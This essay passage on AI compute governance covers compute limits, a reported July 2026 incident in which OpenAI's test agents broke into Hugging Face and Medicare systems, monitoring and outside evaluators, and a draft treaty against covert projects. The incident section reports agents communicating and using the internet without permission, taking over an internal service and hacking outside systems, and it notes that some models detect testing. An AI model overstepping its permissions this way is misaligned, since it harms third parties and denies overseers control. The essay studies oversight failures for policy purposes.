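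The experiments support this only weakly. Neither compute-dependent method improved training at either model size, so the tests never showed the benefit expected at scale. Multi-query attention is mainly meant to make a finished model run faster, which the training tests didn't measure. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they seem to depend on scale too. Both models were tiny by current standards, and training stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run.

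The larger problem is that a method can be most valuable in large runs but still be discovered in small ones. The transformer's inventors first showed its advantage in translation, where their base model used 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and beat a rival trained with over 20 times as much. A single H100 at 30% of its top speed could repeat that run in about three hours. Early versions of the mixture-of-experts design also helped in models much smaller than today's. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments and only see the full benefit later.

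Josephson considers a related objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, that people can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. He replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, few compared with a frontier run but more than most independent researchers can get. This gives companies an advantage, but it is less of an obstacle for a covert project. A hundred H100s and their servers draw about 130 kilowatts, and a government could house them in an ordinary office building.

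#### What past innovations required

The best evidence on how much compute researchers actually used comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. The FLOP figures below come from Barnett's appendix, and the last column converts them to time on eight H100s running at 30% of their top speed.

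| Innovation | Year | FLOP for the reported experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 hours |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 11 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 days |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 9 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 years |
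| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.19 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.6 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.1 years |

Nine of the 36 algorithmic innovations took negligible computation to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. Developing them could still require many chips at once. The hardware used for ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory across chips, was about as fast as 50 H100s.

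Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The result was also about half with a limit of eight H100s per group. Eight H100s fit in one server, so much of the research behind two leading open models could have been done in a room with no outward sign of AI development. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

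The counts weight every innovation equally, though some are more valuable than others. The half that would have survived includes the transformer but not the Chinchilla scaling laws, the 2022 work on how to divide compute between model size and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the remaining gain to that work.

The published experiments also omit failures and early trials, which may have taken much more compute than the successes. Later researchers often had to confirm that a method still worked at scale, and those tests are usually missing too. But the published experiments can also overstate the compute needed, because the inventors had plenty and little reason to use less. A group with eight chips would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas it could test with little compute. The study covers only innovations in the main training run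 of open models, so it can't show how much compute closed companies needed for their own discoveries.

The compute used to develop an algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, excluding innovations that took negligible work. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, since the computing speed that a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress. Such work would still be hard to see from outside, because 1,000 H100s and their servers would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. At 30% of their top speed, they could do 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 39 days.

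## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a visible developer, an unseen danger

A project with a thousand chips could escape notice, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was openly training frontier models. In July 2026, it was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. The agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that they were its own.

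A smallpox rash was evidence of the disease itself, but nobody looking at OpenAI's buildings could have learned that one of the models inside was attacking another company.

### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its security team detected the intrusion, and the company made it public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the team did not know which model the system used. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model that anyone could download. The team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the team used an open model instead.

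OpenAI at first thought it might be another victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On July 16 the company contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Four days later, while investigating suspicious activity on its own network, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and that was how OpenAI learned where the attack had come from.

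The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that an internal service had been under the agents' control, and took it offline |
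| July 7 | OpenAI | Resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents in the tests | Broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Disclosed an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Began investigating a new alert on their own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Told the public |
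| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published reports on the incident |

METR and Redwood Research are nonprofit groups that study the risks of AI models.

Hugging Face noticed the harm within days but couldn't identify the source, even with a record of more than 17,000 events. Only the developer could trace the harm to a particular model. Smallpox investigators, by contrast, could look for the source of an infection by asking the patient whom he had met.

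The main model behind the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders would not have learned of it from product announcements. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company already offered to customers, so even an exact figure for its training compute might not have raised suspicion.

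Another incident took longer to become public. On June 18, OpenAI's agents gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. That delay was longer than the roughly eight weeks DeepSeek needed to train V3.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and the 80 incidents may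 vary widely in seriousness.

### Why the data center was no help

Sensitivity and specificity together determine how much a sign should change an observer's mind:

odds of danger after seeing the sign = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

An observer could not tell from OpenAI's data center whether OpenAI was more dangerous than its rivals, because every leading AI company has access to a large data center, whether or not its latest model is dangerous. As a test for danger among these companies, a large data center therefore has a sensitivity close to 100% and a specificity close to zero, so seeing one multiplies the odds of danger by about 1. By comparison, a smoke alarm that sounds in 95% of fires and stays silent 95% of the time when there is no fire multiplies the odds of a fire by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, when it sounds.

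The sign does separate these companies from the millions of organisations that could not train a frontier model, so a government can use it to decide whom to question. Searchers in India used the smallpox rash in a similar way, reporting suspected cases and leaving the diagnosis to a doctor. In AI, though, the people who assess whether a model is dangerous usually work for the company that developed it.

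### The diagnostic test

The closest equivalent to a laboratory test for a dangerous model is an evaluation, a set of tasks that measures what the model can do or how it behaves. ExploitGym, the evaluation under way during the attack, has 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the model can do. The Hugging Face attack came from this test, much as the last smallpox outbreak came from a laboratory that was studying the virus.

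Developers publish some of their results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These usually accompany a release, so they are of little use for a model that stays inside the company.

Evaluations test a model on chosen tasks, while monitoring tracks what it does the rest of the time. In one method, a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and alerts staff if something looks wrong. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the attack.

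Monitoring can fail in three places. The share of dangerous activity that a company stops is

share monitored × share flagged × share acted on

If each step worked 90% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, the company would stop about 73% of such incidents. In this case, the monitors that read the models' reasoning covered none of the activity. Ordinary security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the staff who responded did not understand them. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

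OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is limited evidence that they would catch a different attack.

The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will stop some harmless work, but if it had been in place on June 27, it might have stopped the tests two weeks before the attack.

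#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, a later model, are an example of a diagnosis from inside. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its ranking of dangerous abilities, for cyberattacks. On August 26 it still wrote that such models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". On September 1 it named Astra as its first model at that level.

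Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from Astra's data center, its power draw or its chips. The first warning also came while the model was unreleased, when a government would need it to prepare. But OpenAI defined the level, judged whether Astra had reached it and chose when to tell the public. A company in that position could be tempted to play down a danger that might delay a product, or to exaggerate one to show how capable its product is.

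### Can a developer diagnose its own model?

The best reason to rely on developers is that they have the evidence. They can test a model before anyone else has it, compare versions from different stages of training, and read its reasoning and the records of what it did. Hugging Face's security team was skilled and quick but still needed OpenAI to identify the model. An evaluation also measures abilities directly, so it can reveal differences between two models that used the same amount of compute.

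The July attack is the best argument against relying on developers' own oversight alone. OpenAI had the alerts, the records and the staff, but it restarted the tests four days before the break-in. This may have been partly because information stayed within separate teams. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments.

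Bringing in outsiders just before a release would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because the main model was never going to be released.

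#### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

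OpenAI set the dates the investigators would cover, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information other than the basic terms of the work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI had run its own investigation. The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI to explain why the signs in May did not lead to action.

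The investigators also had too much material to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later said that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

The investigators also acknowledge worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a health inspector who needed an invitation to enter each house would have the same worry.

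### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with access close to an employee's, instead of testing a finished model from outside.

More than 100 researchers and others soon signed an open letter on what this should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators control what they write, disclose the terms of their access, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI published its own principles four days later, which included time for a company to fix problems before the evaluator makes them public (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*,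 2026). This is common practice for security flaws, but it delays the warning to everyone else.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI named four groups on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out METR's terms, and Mother Jones and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe Apollo's.

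| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, with exceptions | OpenAI selects the employees |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Information it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or a trade secret |
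| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what employees say | METR may publish its own assessments without approval, subject to the same redactions | Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof |

METR can comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that something is missing. But METR is the only group with this much access at Anthropic. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

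OpenAI's other arrangements are even narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

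Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes a similar objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group. She points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

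Access to staff matters here because one of OpenAI's teams saw the problem in late May, six weeks before the attack. An outsider who could read internal messages or talk freely to that team might have connected its observations with the alerts of June and July. An outsider who could meet only employees chosen by the company would have had a much smaller chance, because nobody in charge knew that this team was the one to ask.

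Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Officials in Uttar Pradesh who saw colleagues transferred for reporting smallpox had a similar reason to keep quiet.

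It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months could not have ended by early December. Evaluators who find nothing may also have looked in the wrong place, as the smallpox searchers in West Bengal feared. The arrangements are voluntary and exist only at companies everyone already knows about. A covert project would have no outside evaluators, so its own staff might be the only people who ever tested the model.

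## A proposed treaty designed for small, hard-to-see projects

A government with a covert AI project would not invite evaluators in, so its rivals would have to find the project themselves. In 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement intended to make this possible even for projects far too small for satellites to pick out. Its ultimate purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

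Barnett notes that a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and no one can train a dangerous model below the limit. Most of the draft's rules are meant to keep these conditions true.

### The limits

Under the draft:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- A run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must first show its code and data to a joint technical body.
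- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to post-train an existing model.
- Owners must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and keep it in a declared building that inspectors can enter.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. They draw about 20 kilowatts, 1/500 of the load at which satellite searches have worked reliably. The drafters calculate that such a cluster could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warned that developers might evade such rules by spreading training over many small clusters. The draft now limits an unregistered cluster's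 memory as well as its speed.

The agreement would have banned DeepSeek-V3, whose main run took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would probably also have banned R1's reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated at 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures imply about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, assuming V3's speed per chip. But the reasoning training for Microsoft's Phi-4 took under 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, so anyone could repeat it without asking permission. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using powerful models that are already free to download, and hope only to prevent large modifications.

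Existing laws set their thresholds much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the limits in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
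| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| European Union's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Extra safety duties |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Ban |

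The European and Californian laws mainly govern companies that operate openly, and going above their thresholds is legal. MIRI's agreement has to deal with people who hide their projects, and MIRI also wanted its thresholds to leave a margin for better algorithms. It calls these thresholds best guesses. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

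The draft also treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Every such run is therefore a violation, but this doesn't make large runs a better sign of danger. An unauthorised translation model above the limits would break the agreement just as a more dangerous model would, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

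### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of such a treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that known chips aren't used for anything forbidden, track new chips from the factory to monitored buildings, and find existing chips that are hidden.

Governments have a last resort for known chips and new ones, but not for chips whose location they don't know. They can cut power to a monitored data center if inspectors can't tell what it is doing, and they can halt production at the few key factories if they lose track of new chips.

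A lower compute threshold makes known chips more expensive to monitor because more owners could break the rules, but each chip remains about as easy to watch. Hidden sites, however, become much harder to find as they shrink. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on known chips, and two of them, including *Keep the Future Human*, list no method of finding hidden ones.

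The search would get easier with time, because if governments tracked every new chip from the day the agreement began, only older chips could be missing. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country tracks its own chips properly, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

Scher and colleagues rated the methods one country could use to check another. Their ratings are judgments, not test results.

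| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Satellite pictures | Power use | Inspections | Whistleblowers | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some use | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
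| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Some use | Very useful | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 12 days, and satellites probably wouldn't find it. The timetable conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives countries 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit. The drafters evidently don't expect countries to meet that deadline for the smallest clusters.

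### Restricting research

Better algorithms would gradually undo these limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as the drafters assume, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today will take only 10<sup>22</sup> in 4.2 years. A sixfold yearly fall would shorten this to 2.6 years, and a 16-fold one to 1.7. After that, anyone could train such a model without permission, but the drafters want an agreement that could last for decades.

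They therefore propose restricting some research, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover research into making general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, training them outside monitored sites, and improving AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for a particular use, such as diagnosing disease, as long as they didn't improve its general abilities. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list.

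The drafters also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, which by one estimate provided about two years of progress. A completely different kind of AI might need far less compute than neural networks, and the agreement might fail if such an AI succeeded.

Research is harder to see than training. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and the agreement would let anyone keep 16 without registering them. Scher, one of the drafters, considers such small clusters effectively undetectable.

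*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve deal with organisations that have declared themselves, five check how known chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as public statements by national leaders, would not normally count as verification. Scher says some of the 28 are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

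In one promising mechanism, inspectors would review the code for training on monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. This could expose hidden research without anyone having to find where it took place, because many ideas show their value only in large runs. A group might discover a better training method on a hidden cluster of eight chips, for example, but need a far larger cluster to benefit from it. The inspections could miss the method if the group also had a large hidden cluster.

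Inspectors could also test finished models. Without more compute or better methods, developers' models should not improve, so an unexplained gain would suggest forbidden work. But inspectors would need access to the models, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

An AI program inside each company could read all new code and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had shown the program everything and that nobody had tricked it.

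A legal ban might do more than any of these checks, because most researchers want a lawful career and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a large assumption, the 4.2 years above would become 42 years at 10%, so even a poorly enforced ban could gain a lot of time.

The estimate depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a covert project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have fewer employees to interview and fewer people who might report it.

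### Whistleblowers, interviews and inspections

The draft relies heavily on people to reveal violations that satellites can't detect. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

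The drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful at every cluster size, but small projects employ fewer people. Suppose each person who knows of a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

where n is the number who know. For 300 people it is 95%, but for 20 people only 18%. The 1% is invented, and a government could lower the real figure by choosing loyal staff or threatening them. Whistleblowers are therefore also less likely to reveal a project as it gets smaller, though a single well-placed person can still reveal one that has no outward sign at all.

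Interviews with researchers are practical because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could ask former AI researchers what they now do and notice when several leave their jobs at once. Scher also proposes research on lie detection, but concedes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

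A tip or a suspicious interview can lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But no country would have to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. If a satellite search wrongly flagged 1,000 buildings in one country, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. Inspectors could therefore follow up only the best leads, and the country's own police would have to do most of the searching.

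A more serious gap is that an inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one. A veto would at least raise suspicion, and the draft encourages both countries to keep gathering their own intelligence.

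### How much several checks add

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states could build six largely independent layers of verification:

- Security features in the chips record what the chips do.
- Devices on the network intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared.
- Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
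- Staff can report violations through whistleblower programmes.
- Inspectors interview personnel.
- National intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully implemented it. Satellite pictures are only a supplement. The technical layers need years of development and testing, while whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The network devices and sensors are little help with a small hidden project, because somebody has to find the chips before attaching anything to them.

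If the layers really are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals a violation is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

where each p is the chance that one layer does so. Three layers that each work 40% of the time would together reveal 78% of violations, and six would reveal 95%.

In practice, a careful government would weaken several layers at once. If it hires only loyal people, they are less likely to become whistleblowers, contradict themselves in interviews or talk to foreign spies. Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless, so that each layer has a 70% chance of revealing them, and half are careful, so that each layer has only a 10% chance. Each layer still reveals 40% of projects on average, but the chance that at least one layer reveals a project is much lower than if the layers were independent.

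| Layers | Violations revealed if layers are independent | If half the projects are careful | Careful projects revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% | 27% |
| 6 | 95% | 73% | 47% |

Even with all six layers in place, more than half of the careful projects would escape detection, and those may well be the most dangerous. A new layer is therefore most valuable if it relies on something the others don't. Chip sales records, for example, don't depend on whether people at the hidden site stay loyal.

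More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent country, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Inspectors could wait until two layers flag a country before accusing it, which would cut false accusations to about 3%. But if each layer has a 40% chance of detecting a violation, this rule would reduce the share of violations caught from 95% to 77%, even if the layers were independent.

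### What the agreement would cost

Under the draft, a false accusation could start a war. As a last resort, countries may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware on credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never joined the treaty. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but possibly only afterwards. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for covert AI projects much as they looked for secret weapons programmes, and cites a 2004 British review of that work. That review is best known for criticising the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, much of which turned out to be wrong.

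The drafters admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities, burden industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that a government could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers, but they think the greater danger to freedom is that a handful of people could control a superintelligence. This argument is more persuasive to readers who think superintelligence is likely. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny would see mostly surveillance and lost research.

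The intrusion would also grow if the research limits failed, because governments would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thinks the whole approach would require total control of distributed computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls his position the strongest sceptical one and warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The agreement avoids the need for total control only while dangerous training still takes more than a few AI chips.

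Some countries might refuse to join. The drafters estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before another country did. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could impose sanctions. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters. But the drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

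### Three inspections or seven

No set of checks would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

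Each government chose its number by judging how much risk it could tolerate, not from seismology, and the Soviet side also had to consider that inspectors might be spies. If one of 100 ambiguous tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Better leads would improve both chances, but nobody could calculate which was enough. The treaty the countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

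Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not help, because a program that can recognise a forbidden training run from power and network records may also reveal military secrets.

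Daley suggests testing the methods jointly before negotiating positions are fixed, to learn what each method detects and what else it reveals. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. He also considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep building more powerful models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Even this agreement would require checks that work during training, because finding a secret run after somebody has copied the finished model would be too late.
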